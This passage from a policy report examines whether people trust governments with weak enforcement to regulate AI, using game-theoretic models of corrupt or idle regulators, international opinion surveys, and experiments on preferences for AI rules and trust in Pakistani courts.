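R = (1 − α)² × 1/2 × (3/4 − e)

Here (1 − α)² is the chance that both people are uncivic, 1/2 is the share of uncivic applicants whose business earns more than the bribe, and 3/4 is what those businesses produce on average.

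Society prefers regulation when R is larger than A. If e = 1.5 and we ignore the civic bonus, R equals A when 0.5 − 1.5s = −0.375s², where s = 1 − α is the uncivic share. The solution between 0 and 1 is s = 0.37, so the threshold is a civic share of about 0.63.

| Civic share | No regulation (A) | Regulation (R) | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No regulation |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.02 | No regulation |
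| 0.63 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Either |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.14 | Regulation |
| 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.38 | Regulation |

In the bottom row every official is corrupt, but society is still much better off with officials than without them. The bribe keeps out the half of applicants who can't afford it, each of whom would have done more harm than good. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." People know that officials take bribes, but they would like even tighter control because stopping all business would bring the result up to zero.

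Regulation also changes whether civic or uncivic people do better. Civic people do better by the small bonus ε where entry is free, but where officials control entry, uncivic people do better by 3(1 − α)/8, because they can buy permission and collect bribes when serving as officials. So a society below the threshold votes for regulation, families respond by raising uncivic children, and the society ends up with nobody civic and heavy regulation. A society above the threshold ends up with everybody civic and no regulation. Both outcomes are stable.

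However, only the tiny bonus ε makes people prefer to be civic when nobody regulates them. If a dishonest business earned even slightly more than an honest one, the good outcome, in which everybody is civic, would collapse. In the compliance condition, c is this extra profit from cutting corners, and for AI developers it is probably not tiny. Aghion and colleagues do get similar results in an alternative version where civic people gain by cooperating with each other.

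### What the evidence on regulation and distrust covers

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, using survey answers on trust from 1981 to 2003. They measured distrust mainly by the share of people who say you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation mainly by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. After controlling for income, education and population, they found that a country with ten percentage points more distrust had about 15 per cent more steps. The link also held for distrust of companies and of civil servants. The rigidity of employment law was strongly linked to distrust of civil servants, but its link with distrust of other people was weaker and significant only at the 10 per cent level.

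The individual answers fit the idea that fear of business drives the demand for government. Among more than 60,000 respondents, those who distrusted companies were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility for people, while distrust of civil servants made no statistically detectable difference. That is roughly what one would expect if people put up with bad officials because they fear bad firms more, but it doesn't show that distrust of officials makes people want more of them. Aghion and colleagues did find something like this in the former communist countries, where people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable.

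Aghion and colleagues also used the end of communism to test for the reverse effect, of regulation on trust. Between about 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose over 12 percentage points more in the former communist countries than in a comparison group of rich democracies. Distrust of other people and of companies rose too, but those differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the transition confirmed all their predictions, which seems too strong when only one of the three results was significant. So much else changed in those countries that it is hard to attribute any of the rise in distrust to the change in regulation, although they did test for the effects of unemployment, growth and inequality.

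A bigger problem is that the correlation between regulation and distrust does not hold among the poor countries in the sample, even after controlling for education and population. Aghion and colleagues point to former communist countries with high distrust and little regulation, and argue that these had not yet reached an equilibrium. That is possible. Another explanation is that counting the legal steps to open a business measures the law as written, which may differ from what entrepreneurs actually encounter where enforcement is weak.

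The rules they studied govern entry and employment. Enforcing an AI safety rule requires officials to tell dangerous products from safe ones, which the officials in the model cannot do. Much of the AI that people use in poorer countries also comes from foreign companies, so the harm it does would not depend on how local families raise their children. The general idea that distrust creates demand for rules does seem to apply to AI. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer found that distrust goes together with an issue becoming political, which commonly leads to regulation, in cases ranging from aviation to supermarket self-checkouts. They think the link is probably causal for AI regulation in the EU.

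If that is right, people may support an AI law because they distrust AI companies, so their support doesn't show that they trust whoever will enforce it.

Misplaced trust cannot arise in the model. Everyone knows how many of their fellow citizens are civic, and therefore how many officials take bribes, and in equilibrium their beliefs are always correct. The model therefore cannot represent the case that worries Chowdhury and Das, in which a law on paper reassures the public without protecting it.

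### Regulators who would rather not enforce

Enforcement can fail without corruption if it costs officials more than it brings in. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using evolutionary game theory. In this kind of model, people copy others in their own group who are doing better rather than calculating the best strategy, and researchers follow which strategies spread.

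In the model, users decide whether to trust and adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules at a cost k. Unsafe AI benefits users less than safe AI or does them net harm. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not the regulators enforce the rules.

Let x be the share of users who trust AI and y the share of developers who make it safe. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator a further amount v. The regulator's gain from enforcing, compared with doing nothing, is

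−k − x(1 − y)v

which is always negative. Regulators who do nothing always do better, and the others copy them. Once enforcement has gone, developers stop paying for safety, however severe the punishment on the books. What users do then depends on how bad unsafe AI is. If it still leaves them better off than no AI, they all adopt it. If it harms them, nobody does.

Alalawi and colleagues therefore consider a version of the model in which the government pays regulators a reward, w, for each unsafe developer they catch. The gain from enforcing becomes −k + x(1 − y)(w − v), which can now be positive. In one of their simulations, k is 0.5 and w exceeds v by 1.5, so if everybody uses AI, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. But when developers behave safely, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and developers go back to cutting corners.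 In the model, this cycle repeats indefinitely. If unsafe AI does users net harm, trust does not take hold at all.

The reward in this model is close to the one Polinsky and Shavell discuss, but the model's regulators never make false accusations. Where officials invent violations to extort money, paying them per violation is a worse idea than the model implies.

In the other version, users find out whether the regulator has a good reputation and adopt AI only if it does. A regulator that does nothing now loses its funding, B, because nobody adopts. The gain from enforcing becomes

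−k + xB + x(1 − y)(w − v)

With k at 0.5 and B at 4, regulators do better by enforcing even when every developer is already safe, as long as more than one person in eight uses AI on these terms. This breaks the cycle, so safe AI, active regulators and full trust can last without any reward, even where unsafe AI would be harmful.

The result depends on enforcement being cheap. Alalawi and colleagues also try k = 5, to represent technology so sophisticated that violations are hard to catch. Enforcement then costs more than the regulator's whole funding, and when developers behave, it is not worthwhile for the regulator even if every user checks. In cases where unsafe AI would still have been better than none, adoption falls because some users insist on a good regulator and none emerges. This part of the model is the most relevant to poorer countries. People who can audit AI systems can find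 work anywhere, and their salaries depend far more on what companies abroad will pay than on what the finance ministry in Dhaka or Accra can afford. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

Two assumptions make vigilant users more powerful in the game than they are likely to be in practice. The first is that the regulator's funding rises and falls with public adoption of AI. This might be nearly true of an agency funded by fees from licensed systems, but if an agency gets a fixed budget from the ministry, B stays the same whatever users do and drops out of the comparison. The second is that the regulator's reputation is public and accurate, so citizens in the game see directly what the citizen in the Bayesian example had to guess from an occasional fine. If a corrupt regulator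 can build a good reputation by fining its patron's rivals, users who rely on reputation will reward it.

### Users who check AI for themselves

The game also treats trusting AI and adopting it as the same choice. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the earlier game, object to this in *Trust or Check?* and define trust as checking less often. A user deals with the same developer many times, and each check on whether the AI is safe deducts something from the user's payoff. Some users always adopt and never check, some never adopt, and some check every time. Others check at first, then only occasionally after several good experiences.

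This version has no regulators, only a fixed penalty for unsafe AI. If users never check, developers comply only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, which is the earlier compliance condition with the probabilities included in the penalty. A smaller penalty can be enough when users check, because they leave after one bad experience. In one set of simulations, a developer earns 4 from each use of its AI, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1. When users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per use and a safe one earns 3.5. When users check, the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 per round over ten rounds, while the safe one still averages 3.5.

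For a country with weak enforcement, this is the most hopeful result in these models, because it means users can discipline developers when fines don't. But it holds only if checking costs users little. In simulations with that same small penalty, developers became safe and stayed safe when the cost was low. When a check cost an eighth of what a user gains from safe AI, safety repeatedly rose and collapsed. When it cost a quarter, users gave up checking, developers then exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Even in periods when developers are safe, they lose nothing by letting safety slip if no users check.

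A user in this game who pays for a check always learns the truth. That is realistic for someone who can compare a chatbot's answer with a textbook. But a woman turned down for a loan by a scoring system has nothing to compare the decision with, and may not know that AI made it. She effectively cannot check it herself, and depends on someone else, such as a newspaper or a consumer group, to do so and tell her.

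### What regulation can change about trust in AI

Trust in AI also depends on factors other than enforcement and honesty. *Regulating for trust* (2023) draws on research into how people come to trust automated systems. It identifies 16 factors that affect trust in AI and in automation more broadly, and assesses how much regulation can influence each one. Rules about which tasks AI may perform are more likely to affect trust than measures to make people aware of complacency and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question.

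The framework is a classification, not a quantitative model, so it doesn't predict how far trust would move. It suggests that some rules could affect trust even if the public learns nothing about the regulator. If a law keeps AI out of a certain kind of medical decision, patients will not encounter AI there, whether or not they have heard of the law.

That route still depends on the law being applied, but applying it may take less effort than applying most AI rules. An inspector can find out whether a clinic uses AI to make a diagnosis by asking the nurses. Finding out whether a permitted system is accurate for rural patients takes data, specialists and the developer's cooperation. In the compliance condition, a ban on a task therefore has a higher p for the same number of inspectors. But an inspector can't enforce a ban such as Kazakhstan's on social scoring against a ministry that has exempted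 itself.

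## What opinion surveys and interviews show

In the models, a citizen starts with a belief about the regulator and revises it as news comes in. Surveys can measure that starting belief in real countries, but none of the large surveys on AI asks about a particular regulator, and each measures something different. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether they trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. The polling company Ipsos asked whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. The University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG asked about trust in AI itself. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

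### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*, and surveyed Americans separately. In the median country, 55 per cent of adults had at least some trust in their nation's ability to regulate AI and 32 per cent did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Trust was highest in India, at 89 per cent, including 71 per cent who had a lot of trust, and lowest in Greece, at 22 per cent.

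Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48 per cent trusted that companies using AI would protect their data (Ipsos, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI data, shows that trust in government regulation was highest in Singapore, at 81 per cent, and lowest in the United States, at 31 per cent.

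The table sets the two surveys side by side for nine countries that Pew's report singles out. The figures are percentages of adults.

| Country | Pew: trust own country | Ipsos: trust government | How Pew asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 65 | Face to face |
| Indonesia | 74 | 76 | Face to face |
| Israel | 72 | Not surveyed | Face to face |
| Germany | About two-thirds or more | 49 | Phone |
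| Netherlands | About two-thirds or more | 48 | Phone |
| Australia | About two-thirds or more | 46 | Mostly online |
| South Africa | About two-thirds or more | 55 | Face to face |
| United States | 44 | 31 | Online or phone |
| Greece | 22 | Not surveyed | Phone |

The two surveys overlapped in time, but their results for India differ by 24 points. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since people can think a government is responsible without thinking it is effective, and some may come from who answered. A ten-point gap between two countries in either survey therefore means little.

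In these figures, people do not consistently trust cleaner governments more to regulate AI. Most people trust their country to do so in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, which are among the cleaner countries on Transparency International's index, but also in India, Indonesia and South Africa, which score far lower. Greece scores better than those three and has the least trust of all. The Ipsos results are similarly mixed. Singapore, which has one of the best scores in the world, comes first and Indonesia second, while Japan and the United States, which both score well above Indonesia, come last.

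This comparison is only an illustration. Nine countries are too few for a test, and Pew's report mentions most of them because their results were unusually high or low. The index also records the views of experts and business people, not the public, and Greeks may well believe their officials are more corrupt than Indians believe theirs are. A proper test would require asking the same respondents about both corruption and AI in every country in the survey.

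The European Union offers a more controlled comparison, because its AI Act applies in every member state. The proportion of people who trust their country to regulate AI is about three times as high in Germany as in Greece, and the text of the law cannot explain that gap because both countries share it. Greeks seem to distinguish between the EU as rule-maker and Greece as local enforcer, since around four in ten trust the EU to regulate AI, nearly double the share who trust Greece. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply when Pew asked, so these answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

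People can trust a state to regulate AI before it has done much. In both surveys, about three-quarters of Indonesians trust their government to do this, although the AI Ethics Council it promised in 2020 does not exist. If they believe someone is already checking AI systems, their trust isn't warranted.

Pew does not appear to have repeated the question worldwide since. Its newer figures cover only the United States, where 67 per cent of 5,119 adults distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In March 2025, 47 per cent of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI, but the two questions may differ too much to show whether distrust rose.

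In a 2026 survey also included in the AI Index, Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation. In Nigeria, 71 per cent chose science and medicine, while in India 54 per cent chose regulation. Protecting industries is a different aim from protecting patients or borrowers, so the answers are a poor guide to how many people want safety rules. They do suggest that what people want from regulation differs a good deal between countries with weak enforcement.

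### Trust in AI and democracy

The Melbourne and KPMG study surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones, and more optimistic about its benefits (Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*). The emerging group includes some high-income countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In those two countries, and in India, China and Nigeria, over 80 per cent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, between 40 and 48 per cent of employees trusted AI.

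Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper from a Hungarian research institute, looked for a political explanation. They compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. Their outcomes were acceptance of AI, belief that AI is trustworthy, and trust. The trust scale had seven questions, mostly about willingness to rely on AI output and to share information with AI systems. The basic equation is

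average trust = a + b × democracy score + controls

where b is the difference in trust that goes with one extra point of democracy. Kiss and Rosa-García estimated b four times for each outcome.

| What they controlled for | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Age, sex, education and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
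| Both | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

Without controls, a country five points higher on the democracy scale has average trust about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. With all the controls, the difference is about 0.2 points and could be due to chance. The democracy score's links with acceptance and trustworthiness also shrink but remain statistically significant. The results were similar when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

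Kiss and Rosa-García suggest several reasons why less democratic countries might accept AI more readily. People who live with unexplained official decisions may get used to them and demand fewer explanations from a machine. They may also defer to authority or defend the institutions they have. Kiss and Rosa-García don't test these ideas, and they stress that their results are correlations among 47 country averages.

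Controlling for AI literacy alone (what people know about AI, how able they feel to use it, and whether they have had training) removes over 70 per cent of the link between democracy and trust. So respondents in less democratic countries must generally have reported more AI literacy than those in more democratic ones. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that people in poorer countries have heard less about AI. The most likely reason for the difference is that online questionnaires and door-to-door interviews reach different people.

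Democracy is also a poor stand-in for enforcement. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have capable states and restricted politics, while some democracies cannot pay their inspectors. The index includes a component for how well government functions, but the paper uses the total score. The study therefore can't show whether trust in AI is higher or lower where enforcement is weak, although it casts doubt on the simple idea that accountable government makes people trust AI.

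### Why trust might be high where enforcement is weak

Many respondents know little about AI. In Pew's survey, only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Since 71 per cent of Indians had a lot of trust in their country to regulate AI, at least 57 per cent had that much trust without having heard or read a lot about AI. In terms of the Bayesian example, their answers were starting beliefs. They had probably never seen evidence about AI regulation, and they drew on what they think of the state in general.

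People's opinion of the state depends partly on who runs it. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican did, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. India's 89 per cent therefore probably reflects, in part, approval of the current government. Such trust can disappear after an election even if the regulator's staff and budget stay the same.

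Optimism about AI is another possible explanation for public trust. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the difference was 35 points. Ipsos found that people in the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, also tend to expect it to help their economies. People who expect AI to bring jobs may not worry much about whether anyone can police it.

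India fits this explanation less well. Apeejay News reports that 66 per cent of people there told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, and the AI Index records a 14-point rise in nervousness in one year, the largest of any country. Yet 65 per cent trusted the government to regulate AI. Nervous people might trust a government because they need someone to protect them. Similarly, in surveys by Aghion and colleagues, people who were afraid of companies wanted the state to do more.

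Some respondents may also avoid criticising the government in front of an interviewer. Pew asked its questions face to face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and by phone or online in the rest. Apart from Israel, the countries with face-to-face interviews are mostly poorer than the others, so politeness to interviewers and poverty could have the same effect on the results. Poushter and colleagues also note that in a handful of countries, people who did not support the governing party were less likely to answer, which would raise measured trust. Pew did not poll in China, the largest country where criticising the government can be risky, and the Ipsos results on this question also omit it.

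But people in poorer countries do criticise public bodies when they know them. Surveys by the research network Afrobarometer found that people across Africa want elections but do not trust the bodies that run them to keep them free and fair (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026, *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies*). Voters have watched electoral commissions at work, often through disputed counts, while AI regulators in the same countries have no record to judge. High trust in AI regulation may therefore partly reflect that people have had no chance to be disappointed by it.

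The makeup of online samples matters most for the Melbourne and KPMG results. The AI Index warns that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than the general population, which may exaggerate how much Nigerians use AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, more than 80 per cent of Indian employees regularly used AI at work, while Pew found that 14 per cent of Indian adults had heard a lot about AI. Employees are a narrower group than adults, but this gap is too wide for the two samples to describe the same public. Population-wide data also suggest that online samples overstate AI use in poorer countries, since adoption rises strongly with national income.

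The Melbourne researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. These controls help, but they cannot correct for other differences between people in the sample and people missing from it. For example, a graduate in Lagos who has joined an online survey panel probably differs from a graduate in a small northern town with a poor internet connection.

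### Trust in one institution and trust in another

Flanders and Nungsari (2026) argue in *Conditional Values* that trust in regulators, technology companies, scientific experts, the news media and AI systems is not interchangeable, whereas the explanations so far have treated trust as a single quantity. They analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. Among those who gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57 per cent said good.

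Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict that answer from respondents' other answers. The best predictor by far was a general belief that science and technology make the world better. Confidence in social media predicted a favourable view of AI, but confidence in the government and in political leaders sometimes predicted an unfavourable one once the model took the other answers into account. Flanders and Nungsari don't treat these predictive patterns as causal effects.

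The researchers describe two reasons people welcome AI: they trust institutions to govern it (stewardship), or they distrust the people it might replace (substitution). For example, a woman who has to bribe a clerk for a birth certificate might prefer a machine that cannot ask for money. Substitution could therefore produce high trust in AI where corruption is worst. It would also make regulation awkward, since a rule that puts officials in charge of the machine brings back the people she wanted to avoid.

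The data give some support to stewardship. Flanders and Nungsari built a measure from people's confidence in institutions and their beliefs that corruption is low and elections are fair. In a group of ten countries that includes Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa, people who scored higher on this measure were more likely to think AI is good for humanity, after accounting for education, resources and views on science. The same was true in a mostly richer group that includes Sweden, Japan and the United States. Perceived corruption may therefore lower people's opinion of AI within a country, although trust in AI regulation isn't consistently lower in countries with more corruption.

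However, people who trust institutions do not always favour AI. The researchers also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values, without using their answers on AI. In the group they call "institution-trusting civic joiners", 56 per cent of those with an opinion thought AI was good, slightly below the average. The most favourable group, at 62 per cent, had weaker than average confidence in institutions. Its members may see AI as a substitute for institutions, or their secular and individualist outlook may explain the result. Flanders and Nungsari say their data cannot establish either explanation, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace an institution.

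Their paper also shows how much the results depend on whether people who have not heard of AI are counted. About 12 per cent of the whole sample said they had not, and the main analysis necessarily leaves them out. In the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, 66 per cent of those with an opinion were favourable, compared with 61 per cent in the richer group. But more people in those four countries had never heard of AI. If they are counted in both groups, the order reverses, with the favourable share falling to roughly 54 per cent in the four countries and roughly 57 per cent in the richer group. Similar reversals could go unnoticed in any survey that reports only the people who answered.

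### Why Nigerians, Kenyans and Indonesians trust the EU

Majorities in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. The median share across the 25 countries surveyed was 53 per cent. These results are weak evidence that people think the EU enforces its rules and their own governments do not, because few of them have dealt with an EU regulator and they trust other powers too. At least six in ten Nigerians and Kenyans and at least half of Indonesians trust the United States to regulate AI. In all three countries more people trust China on AI than distrust it, although the median share who trust it across the 25 countries was only 27 per cent.

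Pew found that people's trust in the EU, the United States or China to regulate AI tends to follow how much they like that power. In Turkey, for instance, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61 and 17 per cent. People who trust all three powers, despite their very different approaches to AI, are probably not comparing enforcement records.

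Politeness to interviewers cannot fully explain why Nigerians and Kenyans report more trust in foreign regulators. Pew also interviewed face to face in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, where roughly a third of people or fewer trust the EU to regulate AI. The cause of the higher trust is therefore not common to all poorer countries or to everyone interviewed in person.

If people trust the EU because they think well of Europe, a government that copies the EU's AI Act might reassure them when it announces the law. This is a guess, because the survey had no questions about laws modelled on the EU's. The EU would not enforce the copy, though. A Kenyan with a complaint about a loan app would deal with Kenyan officials, and if they failed to reply, her opinion of the EU would no longer matter.

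### What Nigerian lawyers think

People who know the institutions well can be much less trusting. In 2024, Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić collected the views of Nigerian lawyers for *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026). One researcher posted an invitation in a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had joined the Nigerian Bar between 2005 and 2007, and 27 answered a mostly open-ended questionnaire on Google Forms. The paper calls these answers semi-structured interviews, but the researchers could not ask follow-up questions through the form. In December 2024 they also held a focus group with seven lawyers from finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies, whom they had approached at a professional conference.

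The lawyers had little confidence in Nigeria's ability to regulate AI. They mentioned weak enforcement, regulators without technical knowledge, and a public that knows little about its data protection rights. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one said. Another answered no when asked whether existing laws could govern AI. In the focus group, a lawyer at a financial technology company said the firm relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy for it, and a lawyer at a multinational said her employer had not adapted its global AI policy to Nigeria.

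Most of them thought AI could make services more efficient and spread knowledge, but only with legal safeguards and human oversight. They also wanted rules adapted to Nigerian conditions instead of foreign models copied whole. This need not contradict Pew's finding that some Nigerians trust the EU, because a person can think that the EU regulates well but that its rules would fail if Nigerian agencies enforced them.

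The study is a weak basis for claims about lawyers in general. About 7 per cent of those invited replied, and lawyers who worry about AI had more reason to reply than those who don't. All the questionnaire respondents qualified within a few years of one another, and the researchers acknowledge that the participants came mostly from corporate and urban practice. Lawyers also stand to gain work from new legislation. The write-up attributes the remark that Nigeria is not ready for AI to one focus group member in the text and to another in a table, and some quotations in its tables repeat the researchers' own summaries almost word for word.

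Even so, the lawyers gave reasons for their doubts, which Pew's respondents could not do. Those reasons match parts of the compliance condition, since regulators who don't understand AI will detect few violations and weak agencies will collect few fines. One lawyer also asked how people in villages would understand AI. If the lawyers are right that public discussion of AI hardly reaches beyond the elite, most Nigerians will not learn of these weaknesses until something goes wrong.

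This contrast does not show that knowledge destroys trust, because the lawyers and the public answered different questions and the lawyers were a small group who had chosen to take part. In richer countries, knowledge can go with more trust. In the UK, 67 per cent of people with a postsecondary education trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent of those with less education. Whether informed people trust a regulator presumably depends on what the regulator is like.

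### What surveys can say about cause

High trust does not require a working AI regulator, since most Indonesians trust their government on AI without one. A shared law does not ensure similar levels of trust either, since Greeks and Germans live under the same AI Act and differ widely. Rules may still affect trust, which might be even lower in Greece without the Act.

None of these four surveys can reliably estimate the effect of a law, because that requires knowing how people would have answered without it. Each survey either ran only once in each country or changed its question between waves, and most took place before the newest laws existed. None covers Kazakhstan or Vietnam, the two countries in this report with binding AI laws. Even if the surveys had found more trust in countries with AI laws, the trust could have come first, since a popular government may find it easier to pass a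 law.

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems, because they all face the same law and regulator. So Flanders and Nungsari's finding that people who see less corruption think better of AI is more useful than a comparison of national averages. But a cheerful person may give more positive answers about both, and someone who likes the ruling party may see less corruption and also believe the party's promises about AI. Researchers can separate these influences more reliably with an experiment, such as the conjoint experiment one team ran in seven countries.

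A survey conducted before and after enforcement begins would still be valuable, especially if it also covered a neighbouring country without a new law and asked people whether they had heard of the regulator. Vietnam would suit such a study because researchers could still question people before operators of existing AI systems have to comply. But Vietnam is a one-party state, so if trust stayed high after a year without any fines, researchers would have to work out whether people had not noticed the lack of enforcement or had preferred not to say so.

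## What experiments show about trust in regulators

No published experiment appears to vary how strictly a state enforces its AI rules and then measure trust. The closest AI experiment varies other features of the rules, and the rest of the evidence comes from experiments on courts, corruption and pollution.

### Choosing between AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Three features of each proposal varied at random: its purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), its developers (government authorities or technology firms) and its scope (national or international). Participants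 chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

Because chance set the features, the effect of a feature is essentially a difference between two shares:

effect = share chosen among proposals with the feature − share chosen among proposals with the alternative

Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They weakly preferred government to firms and international to national rules, each by 2.9 points. They also chose the proposal that came first on the screen 55.8 per cent of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. The order doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it mattered about four times as much as who would write the rules.

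The table shows the effects by country in percentage points. "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Firms over government | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | −1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | −10.5 | −4.0 |
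| Germany | 21.0 | −5.7 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | −5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | −2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms to rules made by government, while South Africans and Indians had no clear preference. People in all three countries preferred international rules to national ones.

The South African and Indian results are less reliable than you would expect from samples of 2,000. Like other online surveys, this one reached few people with little schooling, about 80 in South Africa and 110 in India. To compensate, the survey company gave some of their answers more than 16 times the weight of an average answer. Without the weights, Indians significantly prefer government to firms, so whether they appear to care who writes the rules depends on how much weight about a hundred people get. Just over half of the Indian respondents also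 failed an attention check, although excluding everyone who failed it hardly changed the results.

### Do people prefer firms because the state is weak?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules made by firms because people look for alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technology. They cite an experiment in Uganda by Milner, Nielson and Findley (2016), *Citizen preferences and public goods*. The researchers described real development projects that were about to start and randomly named either the Ugandan government or a foreign donor as the sponsor. They then measured what people said about the projects and whether they would give something up to support them. Ugandans were more willing to act for projects with foreign sponsors, especially if they already thought their government was corrupt. It made little difference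 which donor the researchers named.

This is good evidence that people who expect officials to steal may prefer someone else to hold the money. It is weaker evidence about technology firms, because a firm that writes AI rules is writing them for itself, while a foreign donor in Uganda sells nothing to the villagers who use its well. The Ugandan result fits the preference for international rules better, since national officials control neither foreign donors nor international bodies. But Germans and Britons, whose states are much stronger, prefer international rules by nearly as much as Brazilians do, so distrust of a weak state is probably only part of the reason.

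The results for separate uses of AI also count against the explanation that people were avoiding a state they distrusted. Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards firms only for AI in the workplace, not for AI in policing or warfare. If distrust were the reason, one would expect them to avoid the state most in policing, where officials would both use the AI and write the rules for it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may see workplaces as the natural business of private companies, which seems a simpler explanation.

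### What the AI experiment leaves out

The proposals did not mention inspectors, fines or courts, so people had to imagine the enforcement. A South African who read "government authorities" may have pictured a competent agency or one that does little. If many pictured the second, some of the support for firms reflects a judgement about enforcement, but the design gives no way of knowing. The wording also concerned who would develop the rules, and a Brazilian could consistently want engineers to write them and the state to punish anyone who breaks them.

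The study used trust to group respondents, not as an outcome. After respondents made their choices, the researchers asked how much confidence they had in their government and in technology companies. Those with more confidence in the government preferred government-made rules more strongly, while those with more confidence in technology companies still favoured them, but only slightly. In most of the countries, people had more confidence in the companies than in the government, and the gap was especially wide in India and South Africa.

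These comparisons show which rules trusting people like, but not whether a rule would make anyone more trusting. Lundgren and Tallberg write that rules matching public preferences are more likely to win public trust, but they take this from earlier research and did not test it. One reason for caution is that, in their own data, people with high confidence in their government were no more likely to support AI regulation than people with low confidence, after accounting for age, education, income and views on AI. This fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that people can want rules without trusting the officials who apply them.

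### Good news about Pakistani courts

*Trust in State and Nonstate Actors* (Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues, 2020) measured trust in a weak public institution before and after people learned something about its performance. The study took place in rural Punjab, Pakistan, where a villager with a dispute can go to a state court or to a panchayat, a council of village elders that does not follow state law. Cases in state courts take two or three years on average. Villagers estimated that a theft case costing 1,000 rupees to settle before a panchayat would cost about 23,000 in court.

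The researchers surveyed 3,858 men in two rounds, in 2015 and 2019. The men said how likely they were to use each institution and played two games for real money. In one, each man received 250 rupees and could give any part of it to a fund that helps other people go to court. In the other, he could invest part of 250 rupees in a neighbour's court case, and the surveyor told him that his return would depend on how effective the courts were. He also made both decisions about panchayats, with separate money.

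A surveyor then told most of the men that a new policy in Multan, a nearby district, had cleared 6,000 pending cases in two months and cut the backlog there by 20 per cent. The surveyor also said that the courts in the men's own district had now adopted the policy and might resolve most of their pending cases within a year. The news was true, and 98 per cent of the men had not heard it before. The men then answered the questions and played the games again.

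| Measure | Courts: before | Courts: change | Panchayats: before | Panchayats: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
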